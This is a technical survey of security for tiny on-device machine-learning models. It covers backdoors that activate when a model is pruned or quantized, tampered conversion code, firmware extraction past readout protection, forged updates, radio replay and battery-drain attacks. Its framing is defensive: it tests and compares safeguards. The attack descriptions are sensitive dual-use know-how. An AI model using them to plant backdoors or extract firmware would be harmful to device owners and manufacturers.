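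$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$$

For one picture in a ResNet18 with a pruning-activated backdoor, the margin was 2.55. Pruning 10% of the weights gave 1.61 on the right-hand side, so the formula ruled out a change in the prediction. From 11% it no longer did, and the prediction changed at 17%. The result is weaker than a strict guarantee because $L$ was estimated from the network's behaviour near its original weights. It also covers only one input, and a developer can't calculate the margin for a trigger that nobody has found.

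Compilation comes after all of these steps. If a tool turns the model into machine code, a tampered compiler could in principle add behaviour that appears in neither the 32-bit weights nor the int8 file. QuRA shows that malicious code in a build tool can plant a backdoor without changing the training, but Chen and colleagues attacked only the rounding code, so their results don't show how well such an attack would work through a microcontroller compiler.

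### Checking the model that ships

A malicious model and a malicious converter leave different traces, so a check that catches one can be useless against the other.

| Check | Model trained to change when rounded | Tampered rounding code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the int8 model | Rarely catches it | Catches clumsy attacks |
| Trigger search on the int8 model | Sometimes catches it | Sometimes catches it |
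| Repeating the conversion elsewhere | Doesn't catch it | Catches it if the second converter is honest |
| Looking for errors above half a step | Doesn't catch it | Catches it |

**Testing the integer model** starts with running the full test set on the int8 file, using the runtime that the product will use. At 323 milliseconds per clip, the Arduino would process 1,000 clips in about five and a half minutes. The developer should compare the results with the 32-bit model's, both for each class and on average. Hong and colleagues made a ResNet18 that failed on one class, but only after quantization. Quantization reduced its accuracy on that class from 98.9% to zero, but its overall accuracy only from 92.5% to 83.2%. In a model with hundreds of classes, a failure in one class would barely change the average.

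These comparisons won't reveal a backdoor if no test input contains the trigger, so the developer should also rebuild the int8 model in floating point and search it for triggers. A pattern that changes the quantized model's outputs but not the original's would be strong evidence of a quantization-activated backdoor. Patterns that change both models' outputs are harder to interpret, because a search can also find ordinary adversarial examples.

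**Reproducible conversion** means the same inputs always produce the same file. The developer records the 32-bit model, the converter's version and settings, and the calibration samples. A second person repeats the conversion on another machine, with a copy of the software from a separate source, and compares the files. If they differ, either the process has harmless randomness or someone has interfered. The comparison misses tampering if both copies of the converter contain the same malicious code. It also misses a backdoor like the one in Ma and colleagues' model, because a clean converter reproduces it every time.

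Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the quantized weights with the originals. Rounding to the nearest step keeps every error within half a step, which is 0.01 for a scale of 0.02. A weight of 0.106 should become 0.10. If the file contains 0.12, the error is 0.014, so the converter didn't round to the nearest step. The developer has to allow for any layers that the converter merged before rounding. The test also flags legitimate methods that deliberately round differently, such as EFRAP, so it suits only converters that are supposed to use nearest rounding.

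**Calibration data**, the samples used to set the range of the activations, need the same care as training data. Someone who replaces them can make the quantized model less accurate. When Ma and colleagues calibrated a CIFAR-10 model with pictures of road signs, its clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.9%. The backdoor worked almost every time with either calibration set, so choosing better samples does not prevent that attack. A developer who converts the model in-house also avoids sending recordings of real users to an outside service, where malicious code could use them to build a trigger.

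Last, the developer compares the tested file with the finished firmware. If the build process stores the model as a C array, the developer can extract the array's bytes from the image and check that they match the file. If a tool has turned the model into machine code, there is no separate file to compare, so the developer has to run the test inputs on the device.

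## Reading and replacing the firmware

Every unit ships with the tested model in its flash memory, where a buyer can try to copy or replace it.

### Ways into the flash

The model is usually stored in flash memory with the application code, the runtime and any keys. Manufacturers program and test the chip through a debug port, a few electrical contacts that let a computer stop the processor, inspect it, and read or write memory. If the port stays open in the finished product, anyone with the right adapter can copy the firmware. Some products also keep a serial port that accepts commands. Huckelberry and colleagues cite work by Vasile and colleagues, who extracted memory through such interfaces from three Amazon products and from devices by Google, LG, Samsung and Asus.

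A separate memory chip is even more exposed. Any device that supports the chip's standard interface can copy its contents, even if the microcontroller's debug port is locked. An attacker can also record the signals on the wires between the two chips while the microcontroller loads the model.

A programming error can expose the model without a debug port. Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez (2024), in *Model theft attack against a tinyML application*, copied a complete digit-recognition model through the ordinary serial port of an open-source microcontroller, which they emulated on a reconfigurable chip. The program didn't check the length of incoming data, and the microcontroller had no memory protection, so injected code could read all of the data memory. They had planted the error themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common such errors are.

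A chip may block reading of its firmware but allow writing, or the reverse. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) describes a chip with a lock that prevented its flash from being read but allowed it to be erased. No known non-invasive or semi-invasive method defeated the lock. A chip erased this way can normally be programmed again, so a lock against reading doesn't necessarily stop someone from installing different firmware.

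An attacker who can write firmware but not read it has to replace the whole program, and the device will probably stop working properly. An attacker who can also read the firmware can change a few weights, or the code that prepares the sound, and the owner is much less likely to notice because everything else still works.

### What a copied model reveals

For a keyword spotter, a copied model file would contain roughly the following. The weight is the one from the earlier rounding example.

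| In the file | Example | What a thief learns |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, in order | Convolutions, then a final layer | The network's structure |
| Input and output shapes | 49 by 10 numbers in, 12 scores out | What the model expects and returns |
| Integer weights | 43 | The stored numbers |
| Scale and zero point | 0.005 and 0 | The value the integer stands for, 0.215 |

The model file is easy to find in a copy of the memory. Porsia and colleagues explain that Google's format puts a fixed identifier near the start of each model and records the positions of its parts. A thief doesn't need to know the file's length, and the standard runtime can load the copy unmodified. To use a stolen keyword model, the thief also needs the code that turns sound into the 49-by-10 grid, which is usually in the same firmware.

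A black-box attacker can only play sounds and see which word the device reports. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how a small change to each of the 490 inputs would affect every score, and can do so on a fast computer without touching the device again. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes it far easier to find adversarial examples, infer membership and extract training data.

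Their case is weaker for membership inference. They also cite a proof that the best possible attack needs only the model's error on the record being tested, so the weights add nothing. A black-box attacker can calculate that error if the device reports confidence scores. If it reports only a hard label, a stolen copy still helps, because the copy produces the scores that the device doesn't report.

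A thief who copies a quantized model can't recover its original weights, but does get the rounded weights that the product runs on. Butt and colleagues recommend quantized models as a protection against theft, reasoning that without the original weights a thief couldn't understand the model or modify it for another use. With a scale of 0.005, for example, the integer 43 stands for any weight between 0.2125 and 0.2175. The thief can't tell that the original was 0.2134, but has the same rounded value, 0.215, that the product uses.

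The paper's own experiment contradicts the rest of the argument. The experiment calculated white-box attacks on a trainable network rebuilt from a quantized file. Changing each pixel by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the emotion classifier's accuracy from about 91% to zero, just as it did for the unquantized model. A thief could also train the rebuilt network further and sell it in another product.

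### Locked ports and readout protection

The crudest way to close a debug port is to remove its contacts from the circuit board, but Huckelberry and colleagues note that someone with the right equipment can put them back. A lock inside the chip is better. STMicroelectronics calls its version readout protection. Obermaier, Schink and Moczek (2020), in *One Exploit to Rule them All?*, describe how the levels work on its STM32F1 chips and similar ones from other makers:

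| Level | Debug port | Flash | Returning to a lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open | Readable and writable | Not applicable |
| 1 | Open, with access to working memory | Blocked | Erases the firmware |
| 2 | Closed | Blocked | Impossible |

Level 1 leaves the working memory readable, including recent sound, intermediate results and any weights or keys the program has decrypted. Level 2 prevents this, but the manufacturer then can't use the port to examine faulty units that customers return. Only one of the six chips the researchers tested had a level 2. Neither level would stop an attack like the one by Porsia and colleagues, because the program itself must be able to read the model.

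Researchers have found flaws in this kind of lock. Obermaier and Tatschner, in *Shedding too much Light on a Microcontroller's Firmware Protection*, found three weaknesses in the STM32F0 family. According to a January 2018 post in the manufacturer's forum thread *Readout protection cracked on STM32*, no other STM32 family was affected. That may have been true of those weaknesses, but by 2020 researchers had found a different flaw in the STM32F1 that exposed up to 94% of the firmware.

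Obermaier and colleagues then tested an original STM32F103 and five competing chips from three other manufacturers. All six blocked a debugger from reading the flash directly, but the researchers still recovered the entire firmware from each, using cheap equipment and no specialist laboratory.

Several of the flaws arose because the lock blocked the debugger from the flash but still let it observe or redirect the processor, which had to read the flash to run. Extraction took about a minute on one chip and ten minutes on another. A slower method recovered between 89% and 94% of the flash on three chips in less than an hour. GigaDevice's chips had a further weakness because they keep the flash on a second piece of silicon inside the package, which recreates the problem of external memory on a smaller scale.

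Some of the chips the researchers bought as cheap STM32F103s were another company's product with altered markings. A manufacturer that checks one chip's published security record may therefore ship a different chip that has its own flaws.

None of these tests covers the newest chips, which may be harder to attack. But a device can stay in use for years after its designers choose a chip. Repeating a known attack also generally costs much less than developing it, according to NCC Group's *Microcontroller Readback Protection*.

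### Execute-only memory and encrypted flash

Execute-only memory lets the processor run code but prevents anything, including other code on the same chip, from reading it as data. Chip makers added it mainly so that one company could supply secret code to another company's developers. In *Taking a Look into Execute-Only Memory*, Schink and Obermaier (2019) recovered such code automatically on chips from several makers. Protected code shares the processor and working memory with other code, so they could infer each instruction from the changes it caused there.

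Texas Instruments' IP Encapsulation, a related feature, prevents a debugger from stepping through protected code one instruction at a time. *RIPencapsulation* (2023) showed that an attacker can still step through it by interrupting the processor after each instruction.

Execute-only memory also works poorly for a neural network, because the runtime has to read the weights as data. To use it, a developer would have to build the weights into the instructions. The shortest Arm instructions take two bytes, so a one-byte weight would need about twice the space.

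Encryption suits weights better. If the flash holds only an encrypted model, someone who copies an external memory chip gets nothing useful without the key. Huckelberry and colleagues warn that constantly encrypting and decrypting data may take too much time and power on the smallest devices, although a compact version of AES, the standard cipher, needs less than 1 KB of code. The chip also has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, so malicious code running on the device may be able to read them then. Encryption alone doesn't verify who wrote the data, so an attacker may still be able to damage the model or replace it with an older encrypted copy.

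### Secure boot, device keys and attestation

Secure boot protects against rewritten firmware. When the device starts, a small program computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte does, and checks the manufacturer's signature on that hash with a public key built into the chip. Firmware without a valid signature doesn't run. Huckelberry and colleagues describe secure boot as affordable and readily available on microcontrollers.

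The signature that secure boot checks has to cover the model as well as the code, which a developer could overlook when the model has its own area of flash for separate updates. Secure boot doesn't keep the firmware secret or stop an attacker who exploits a programming error after the device has started. It will accept a backdoored model if the manufacturer signed it, and it will accept an old version with known flaws unless it also checks version numbers. Researchers have also bypassed secure boot by disturbing the chip while it ran.

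Giving each device its own key limits how far an attack spreads, because an attacker who extracts one key has to start again on the next device. But this does little against model theft, because every device contains the same model and a thief needs only one copy.

Attestation lets a server check a device remotely. Protected code on the device hashes the firmware and signs the result with the device's own key, and the server compares the hash with the expected one. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, point out that attestation establishes which software is installed but not what the device computes afterwards. Malicious code could still send a false result.

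A proof of execution covers that gap. The protected code signs a statement that a particular function ran from start to finish and produced a particular output. The server doesn't need to see the recording or picture, so the owner's data can stay on the device. But the proof would also be valid for a command injected with a laser, because the expected code would still have read the microphone and processed the false signal correctly.

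### TrustZone and the smallest chips

Attestation and key storage need a part of the chip that ordinary software can't reach. On many Arm microcontrollers, TrustZone provides one. It divides memory and connected hardware between a Secure World and a Normal World. Code in the Normal World can't read secure memory and can enter secure code only at a few approved points. Designers usually put keys, secure boot and attestation in the Secure World and the application and radio software in the Normal World, so an attacker who takes over the radio code can't read the keys.

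TrustZone doesn't correct errors in the secure code, and the switch between the secure and non-secure worlds can have flaws too. *Return-to-Non-Secure Vulnerabilities on ARM Cortex-M TrustZone* (Ma, Tan et al., 2023) showed that attackers can exploit the fast switching mechanism to run code of their choice. TrustZone also doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who taps the wires to an external chip can still read the data on them.

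Some TinyML-class microcontrollers offer TrustZone. According to Design & Reuse's *Introducing ARM Cortex-M23 and Cortex-M33 Processors with TrustZone for ARMv8-M*, both of these small processors include it. Kiri and colleagues used a Cortex-M33 board with 256 KB of working memory, less than any of the three TinyML boards compared in Huckelberry and colleagues' 2024 survey. Huckelberry and colleagues wrote that TinyML-class microcontrollers don't offer TrustZone, but they named only the Cortex-M0 and M0+. They were correct about those two processors, which still matter because Texas Instruments' new chip for under a dollar uses a Cortex-M0+.

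Chips without TrustZone can use a simpler kind of isolation. Porsia and colleagues suggest running the code that handles incoming commands with few privileges and the neural-network runtime with full privileges, and using a memory protection unit so that only privileged code can access the model. The chip they attacked had neither privilege levels nor a memory protection unit.

Kiri and colleagues would object to trusting the runtime so much, because it is a large program and an error in it could expose everything else in the protected area.

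### What protected inference costs

Some models are too large to run entirely in TrustZone's Secure World. Kiri and colleagues' image classifier, for example, takes up 76.4 KB, but their board has only 64 KB of secure working memory. Earlier systems divided the model and kept only its most sensitive layers in the Secure World. *SecureQNN* (Costa, Gomes and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a system for microcontrollers. *IP Protection in TinyML* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested another on seven models and reduced the time overhead of protection by 40% on average. Both designs still need neural-network code in the Secure World.

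VECODI keeps that code out of the Secure World. Before an inference, the Secure World disables interrupts so that no other program can run, and unlocks an area of ordinary memory that contains the model and the inference code. It locks the area again when the inference ends. This reduced the trusted code from 34,865 lines to 1,523. The researchers encrypted the last three layers, 38.6 KB, and left the other 37.8 KB readable in flash.

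A thief can therefore copy about half of this model and try to train replacements for the missing layers. Developers can encrypt the whole model instead, but then the device needs enough working memory for a complete decrypted copy. For the benchmark's keyword model, that copy would take up to 52.5 KB, more than the Texas Instruments chip's total working memory.

| Step | Time | When it happens |
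|---|---|---|
| Authorising a user | 457 ms | When permission changes |
| Checking the code and decrypting the layers | 76.6 ms | Once per session |
| Inference without protection | 1,160.9 ms | For comparison |
| Inference with protection | 1,161.8 ms | Every time |
| Signing a proof of execution | 230.4 ms | When someone requests a proof |
| Erasing the decrypted layers | 2.6 ms | End of the session |

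Kiri and colleagues report an overhead of 0.83 milliseconds per inference, or 0.07%, which is accurate for keeping the model secret after the initial set-up. Adding a signed proof makes each inference take about 20% longer, though signing results would slow down any system by a similar amount. Set-up time grew steadily with the amount of encrypted data, from 19.3 milliseconds for 5 KB to 76.6 milliseconds for 39.5 KB. If the trend continues, a fully encrypted keyword model would take about 98 milliseconds to set up.

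The overhead figure doesn't include the effect of disabling interrupts, which leaves the board unable to respond to a timer or a radio message for more than a second during each inference. That may be acceptable for a camera that takes an occasional picture, but not for a device that controls a motor. A faster model would shorten the pause.

The Secure World also counts inferences and stops running them at a limit set by the model's owner, which makes it harder to copy the model from its answers. In tests, the board blocked attempts to read the protected memory, reuse an old request and exceed the limit. The researchers ran only one test for each type of attack, and assume that the secure code has no errors. A reset during a session could leave decrypted weights in ordinary memory, so they propose erasing that memory at start-up. Their design doesn't defend against someone who measures the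 chip's power use or physically disturbs the chip.

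## Radio links, model updates and the memory that protection needs

A locked chip protects its model from someone who holds the device, but devices often send results and receive new models by radio. Anyone in range can record these messages or send fake ones.

### Reading, repeating and inventing results

Suppose a doorbell camera sends "person" or "no person" to a server every minute. If the messages have no protection, a burglar nearby has several options:

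| Attack | What the burglar does | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Reads a week of results and learns when the house is empty | Encryption |
| Replay | Blocks the camera's signal and resends an old "no person" message | A counter in each message, protected by a secret key |
| Forgery | Invents results, or floods the server with thousands of them | A code that takes a secret key to compute |

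Encryption alone doesn't stop a replay, because the burglar can resend a message without reading it. The usual remedy is to number the messages and add a message integrity code, a short value calculated from the message and a secret key. Once the server has accepted message 57, it rejects a resent copy as old, and if the burglar changes the number to 58, the code no longer matches. The camera has to store its latest message number through a battery change, or the server will reject its genuine messages too.

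The timing of encrypted messages can reveal their content. If a camera transmits only when it sees a person, an eavesdropper can tell that someone is there without decrypting anything. Sending a message of the same length every minute hides these events but uses more energy.

### What the radio protocols protect

Huckelberry and colleagues name Bluetooth Low Energy, Zigbee and LoRaWAN as the usual wireless protocols for TinyML, because ordinary internet protocols need more memory and computation. All three can encrypt messages with AES.

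**Bluetooth Low Energy** connects wearables and sensors to a nearby phone or hub. Its encryption is optional and depends on pairing, in which the two devices agree on a key. In the earliest versions, someone who recorded the pairing could often work out the key. Bluetooth 4.2, released in 2014, added a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two devices derive a shared key from messages that don't reveal it to a listener. But a sensor with no screen or buttons usually can't check which device it is pairing with. An attacker who is present during pairing can pair with the sensor and the phone separately, then read and alter everything they send each other. Huckelberry and colleagues report that weak pairing methods have left the protocol open to interception through many revisions. A secret code printed on the device can prevent this attack if the phone and sensor both use it in the pairing.

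**Zigbee** links lights, locks and sensors in a building. It encrypts and authenticates the payload, but all devices normally share one network key, so an attacker who extracts it from a cheap bulb can read other devices' messages. A new device has to receive that key safely, and older products often protected it with a default key that became public. Newer versions support a separate code for each device, and the 2023 revision added a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Device addresses are always unencrypted, which helps an attacker who wants to drain a particular battery.

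**LoRaWAN** carries small messages over several kilometres. The manufacturer installs a secret key in each device, and the device derives session keys from it, one to encrypt the payload and another to compute integrity codes. According to Huckelberry and colleagues, version 1.1 fixed many of the well-known weaknesses, including those that allowed replay, eavesdropping and false acknowledgements. However, a 1.1 device can fall back to an earlier version to work with an older network, which may make some of the old attacks possible again.

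Bluetooth and Zigbee protection normally ends at the phone or hub, which can read the results before it forwards them. Protecting them all the way to the server requires another layer of encryption, usually TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic.

### Why a checksum doesn't stop forgery

Developers update devices to fix flaws and add features. *Secure Update of IoT Devices over Low Data Rate Wireless Networks* (Fitschen, 2021) also lists adjusting AI models as a reason. Minerva, an update system for TinyML, checks each update only with a checksum, a number calculated from the data. Huckelberry and colleagues say many other TinyML update systems are equally simple.

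A basic checksum adds up all the bytes and keeps the remainder after division by 256. Suppose part of a model contains the bytes 43, 17 and 200. They add up to 260, so the checksum is 4. If radio interference changes 43 to 42, the device calculates 3, detects the mismatch and requests the data again. An attacker who wants to change 43 to 90 can calculate the new checksum, 51, and send it with the altered model. The checksums then match, so the device installs the update. A longer or more complex checksum has the same weakness, because the attacker can calculate it too.

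Minerva also sends the firmware unencrypted, so anyone who records one full transmission has the whole model. Huckelberry and colleagues describe how an attacker who understands the update system could send firmware that forwards all sensor data to another server, replace the model, or disable the device.

A digital signature, like the one secure boot checks, prevents the forgery. The private key that creates it stays on the manufacturer's systems, so someone who takes a device apart finds only the public key, which can't create signatures.

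A newer tool, TinyMLDelta, sends only the differences between the old model and the new one. According to *TinyMLDelta Brings Safe, Lightweight Updates to Edge AI*, it rejects a patch if the new model needs operations, input formats or memory that the firmware doesn't provide. It also recovers from a power cut in the middle of an update. These features protect against accidental failures, but authentication was still only planned. The planned method, AES-CMAC, uses the same secret key to create and check an authentication code. If every unit has the same key, an attacker who extracts it from one can forge updates for all of them.

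### From the build server to the restart

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has designed a more complete system called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). It is built around a manifest, a small signed file that describes the update and how to install it. Huckelberry and colleagues call SUIT the IETF standard and cite RFC 9019, but IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* lists that document as informational. The manifest format was still waiting for publication as a standard in September 2026.

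The version described by Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest*, would handle a new keyword model roughly as follows:

| Step | What happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The server puts the model's hash, the type of device and a sequence number in the manifest, then signs it | |
| Signature check | The device verifies the signature before it reads the rest of the manifest | Forged updates, and malformed manifests from strangers |
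| Version check | A device at number 12 rejects number 11 | A return to an old version with known flaws |
| Compatibility check | The device compares the maker and device type with its own | Installing a doorbell's model on a thermostat |
| Download and installation | The device fetches the model, stores it and compares its hash with the one in the manifest | Altered or incomplete files |
| Restart | The start-up code checks the manifest and the model again, then runs the firmware | Changes made after installation |

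The signature protects the manifest, which contains the model's hash, so the manufacturer can store the files on a server it doesn't trust. Moran and colleagues say that someone who takes over such a server can at most deny service. That can still be serious, because a device that never receives a fix keeps its flaw.

The version check can conflict with recovery. If the newest firmware crashes, the device may need to return to the previous version, which could be the one with the flaw. The specification lets designers allow this, but notes that a trusted execution environment may have to refuse to start instead. A wrong choice leaves the device unusable or exposed to the old flaw, so a developer should decide before releasing the first update.

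SUIT also requires a device to keep working after a power failure or lost connection interrupts an update. The device can keep a small recovery program that starts the update again, or a journal of completed steps. It can also have two firmware slots, often called A and B. The running firmware writes the new version into the other slot, so a complete copy of the old version remains if the update fails.

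The sender can also encrypt the update. *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley and colleagues, 2025) lists machine learning models among the payloads to encrypt and describes two ways to protect the encryption key. One uses a secret that the sender and device already share. The other uses Diffie-Hellman and needs only the device's public key, so the sender doesn't have to store a secret for every device. Either method hides the model from someone who records the update, but not from a buyer who can read the device's flash.

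None of these checks helps if an attacker controls the build server and can use its signing key. A manifest can carry several signatures, so a manufacturer can require a second one from a separate system or person.

### Updating part of the firmware

RIOT-ML adapts RIOT, a small open-source operating system, for TinyML and includes SUIT. Developers can use it to replace only the model, or even a single layer. On a LoRaWAN radio link at the slowest European setting, a message carries at most 51 bytes, so the benchmark's 52.5 KB keyword model takes about 1,050 messages, while a 500 KB firmware image would take about 10,000.

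Huckelberry and colleagues say that RIOT-ML's network code, SUIT support and cryptography together take up about 55 KB of storage. They consider that practical, but warn that an operating system adds code that may have its own flaws. They also note that outside developers have examined RIOT-ML much less than they have examined more established software.

A partial update needs the same protection as a full one. A forged final layer alone can make a keyword spotter ignore its wake phrase, and a genuine new layer may not work with the layers already on the device. The manifest should therefore specify the exact model version the update applies to, and the developer should test the complete updated model before signing the update.

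### When the model file is the attack

The runtime reads the size and position of each block of numbers from the model file. If it uses a false size or position without checking it, it may read or overwrite memory unrelated to the model. An attacker can use this to crash the device or, in the worst case, run code on it.

TensorFlow's security advisories document such flaws in TensorFlow Lite, the version of Google's runtime built for phones. One from 2020, CVE-2020-15211, concerns the indices that locate each operation's inputs and outputs in a list. An index of −1 means that an optional input is missing, but the loader accepted −1 everywhere, even for outputs. A crafted file could therefore make the runtime read and write at a fixed place outside the list. According to the advisory, the possible reads and writes are very limited.

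CVE-2022-23561 was more serious because a crafted model could overwrite the records that the memory allocator uses to track free space, which under certain conditions let the attacker write anywhere in memory. Another flaw, CVE-2021-29591, allowed a model whose operations formed an endless loop, so inference never finished. On a battery-powered sensor, the loop would also drain the battery unless a watchdog timer restarted the chip.

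TensorFlow Lite Micro reads the same file format but manages memory differently, so these flaws don't necessarily affect it. For example, it has no general allocator to corrupt while it runs. But on a microcontroller without memory protection, a write outside the model's memory could reach the radio code or the keys.

Checking the signature before opening the file keeps strangers' files away from the runtime, but it doesn't help a developer who downloads a malicious model and then signs it for release. Developers can guard against this by checking the file's structure on a PC and running it there in an isolated test program, where a crash does no harm. Building the file from the weights with a trusted converter is safer still, because the stranger then doesn't control the sizes and positions recorded in the file. Tools that translate the model into machine code remove the file reader from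 the device, but the tool on the developer's computer still has to read the untrusted file.

Fixing the runtime takes a firmware update. A system that can replace only the model leaves the flawed code in place.

### Does TLS fit beside a model?

In TLS, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on a key, then encrypt everything they send. Huckelberry and colleagues say in their introduction that TLS can't run on TinyML devices, but their later analysis says only that it may be difficult, if possible at all. Tsiatsikas and colleagues repeated the stronger claim in 2026, listing TLS among the defences the survey found computationally infeasible.

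The survey based this on the published sizes of software libraries and on a keyword model that needs 216 KB of working memory and 687 KB of flash, which is much larger than the 52.5 KB model in the benchmark. On a board with 320 KB of working memory and 1 MB of flash, the keyword model leaves 104 KB of working memory and 337 KB of flash. The survey gives 102 KB and 312 KB, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

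Newer measurements allow a better estimate. *Where the SRAM Goes* (Fadli, Riwurohi and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same networked program for a microcontroller with 64 KB of working memory. One is written in C with FreeRTOS and lwIP, a common network stack, and the other in Rust with the smoltcp stack. Espressif, which makes the ESP32 chips, reports that the Mbed TLS library used 42,196 bytes of working memory in its default configuration. The table uses the C program's figures and counts 1,024 bytes as 1 KB.

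| | Working memory | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 320 KB | 1,024 KB |
| Keyword model | 216 KB | 687 KB |
| Network program in C | 62.3 KB | 75 KB |
| Mbed TLS | 41.2 KB | 45 to 300 KB |
| SUIT support | No figure | 55 KB |
| **Remaining** | **0.5 KB** | **162 KB, or 93 KB too little** |

The flash estimate is on the high side, because the 55 KB for SUIT already includes a network stack. A developer who leaves out unneeded TLS features should have enough flash. The problem is working memory, since half a kilobyte leaves no room for the update code or the rest of the application.

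Ordinary configuration changes free much of that memory. Espressif cut Mbed TLS's memory use to 22,013 bytes, mainly by allocating message buffers only when needed. Fadli and colleagues found that networking took 40,719 bytes in the C version of their program and 9,316 in the Rust version, because lwIP reserves memory for peak traffic in advance. The complete Rust program used 14.2 KB.

| Network program | Left with default TLS | Left with smaller TLS buffers |
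|---|---|---|
| C, 62.3 KB | 0.5 KB | 20.2 KB |
| Rust, 14.2 KB | 48.6 KB | 68.3 KB |

These sums combine measurements from different chips, and nobody seems to have tested the exact combinations. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) warns against giving TLS a single figure for memory use or delay, because both depend on the library, its version, the processor and the settings. Still, three of the four combinations leave at least 20 KB, so the survey's example doesn't show that TLS is impossible.

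The device may not need all this memory at once. Much of the model's 216 KB is probably the arena, which is idle between inferences. A developer could pause the keyword spotter, set up the TLS connection in part of the arena, and then restart the spotter. The device would miss anything said in the meantime.

### TLS on real microcontrollers

Developers had run TLS on such chips before the survey appeared. *OTA-TinyML*, published in 2022, describes fetching six types of model over HTTPS, which uses TLS, and running them on seven common microcontroller boards.

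In *Testing TLS 1.3 PQC on constrained devices and microcontrollers* (2026), Gillot, Buchanan and Turino ran complete TLS 1.3 handshakes, the exchanges that open a connection, on a Raspberry Pi Pico W. The board has 264 KB of working memory and a Cortex-M0+, one of the simplest Arm processors. Of the 36 combinations of cryptographic methods they tried, all 18 with conventional signatures worked, and one common pairing took 334 milliseconds. The device ran out of memory in 15 of the other 18, which used signatures designed to resist future quantum computers.

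This is strong evidence that the processor is fast enough, but weaker evidence that TLS fits in memory alongside a model, because the researchers didn't run a model or measure free memory. They also turned off the check that a trusted authority had issued the server's certificate. A real product needs that check to reject an impostor's certificate.

Delays vary with the software as much as with the chip. *Atlas* (2026) reports that TLS added 24 milliseconds on an ESP32. On another ESP32, Gillot and colleagues measured 126 milliseconds for a full handshake with one common key-exchange method and 999 milliseconds with another. The second was slower because their library had no optimised code for it on that processor.

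Protection against quantum computers needs more memory. *Post-Quantum Entropy as a Service for Embedded Systems* (2026) measured peak heap use on an ESP32 at 34 KB without encryption and up to 97 KB with quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. Using 97 KB would take nearly all the memory the survey's keyword model leaves free. A device that signs its own results also needs stack memory to create each signature. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) measured this on the Pico W's chip at 50.6 KB for the smallest standard signature setting and 119.6 KB for the largest.

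TLS doesn't fit on some smaller chips. Fadli and colleagues' C program left only 1,760 bytes free out of 64 KB, even without TLS or a model. The Texas Instruments chip described earlier has 32 KB in total, less than lwIP alone used. Such a device can encrypt its messages with AES and a key installed at the factory, which takes far less memory. But anyone who later extracts that key can decrypt every message they have recorded. The temporary keys in a normal TLS 1.3 handshake prevent this.

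A slow link can also rule out TLS. According to *Bidirectional TLS Handshake Caching for Constrained Industrial IoT Scenarios* (2025), even a simple handshake adds kilobytes of traffic, more than half of it certificates. That is a lot for a LoRaWAN sensor that sends a few bytes at a time.

Updates also need memory. Two slots for the survey's 687 KB keyword firmware would need 1,374 KB, more than the board's entire flash. The developer can add an external memory chip, replace only the model, or keep a small recovery program that downloads everything again after a failure. With a recovery program, the device is out of service until the download succeeds.

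### Draining the battery

A coin cell holds about 2,400 joules. An attacker can drain it by making the device listen, reconnect or run its model more often than the designer planned. The table shows how long the cell would last powering each activity alone.

| What the attacker causes | Energy | How often | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio listening | 15 mJ per second | Constantly | 1.9 days |
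| New TLS connection | 13.8 mJ | Every 10 seconds | 20 days |
| Inference, small model | 1 mJ | Every second | 28 days |
| Inference, costly model | 10 mJ | Every second | 2.8 days |

The radio figure is an assumption, though a realistic one for a low-power radio. The TLS figure comes from a test by Gillot and colleagues on a Wi-Fi board that a coin cell couldn't power. The inference figures fall within the 0.1 to 10 millijoule range that *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) gives for a set of benchmark models.

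Radio traffic is often the easier way to drain a battery. Zigbee doesn't encrypt addresses, so an attacker can send a stream of packets to a particular device. The device has to receive each packet and check its integrity code before rejecting it, so even strong encryption doesn't prevent the drain. Many LoRaWAN sensors avoid most of this problem by listening only briefly after they transmit.

Interrupted updates also waste energy. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) compares two update methods for a small image model on a device that can lose power at any time. Restarting the update took about 67.5 millijoules with the method that had to collect all the new code again, and about 2.5 millijoules with the one that saved its progress. An attacker who can interrupt the radio link might force similar restarts, so saving progress is useful for security as well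 as reliability.

An attacker can usually increase only the number of inferences. A typical TinyML network performs the same number of multiplications for silence, speech or noise, so no sound makes a single inference take much longer. Running time depends on the model, and in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) it was proportional to the size of the model file for three models with the same structure. Networks that stop early on easy inputs are an exception, because an attacker can choose inputs that always make them run to the end.

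An attacker can't make a keyword spotter run more often if it already runs every second, but noise can trigger one that wakes only when it detects sound. If that spotter normally runs 1% of the time, constant noise raises its inference energy to the maximum, a hundred times the normal amount. False matches may use more energy than the extra inference if each one turns on a radio or a larger processor.

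Designers can limit how often the device wakes its radio and make it wait longer after each failed connection, but these limits also affect the owner. If a doorbell saves its battery by ignoring visitors after ten false alarms, a burglar can set off ten false alarms and then approach without triggering an alert.

### Legal duties to provide updates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, legally requires some of these protections. It covers most products that can connect to another device or a network, though some, such as medical devices and cars, have their own rules.

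Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These requirements also apply to products already on the market.

The main requirements apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities and provide free security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Where appropriate, devices must install these updates automatically unless the user opts out. If a sensor has almost no free memory, its manufacturer needs to reserve space for five years of fixes before sales begin.

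## Altered inputs and copying by query

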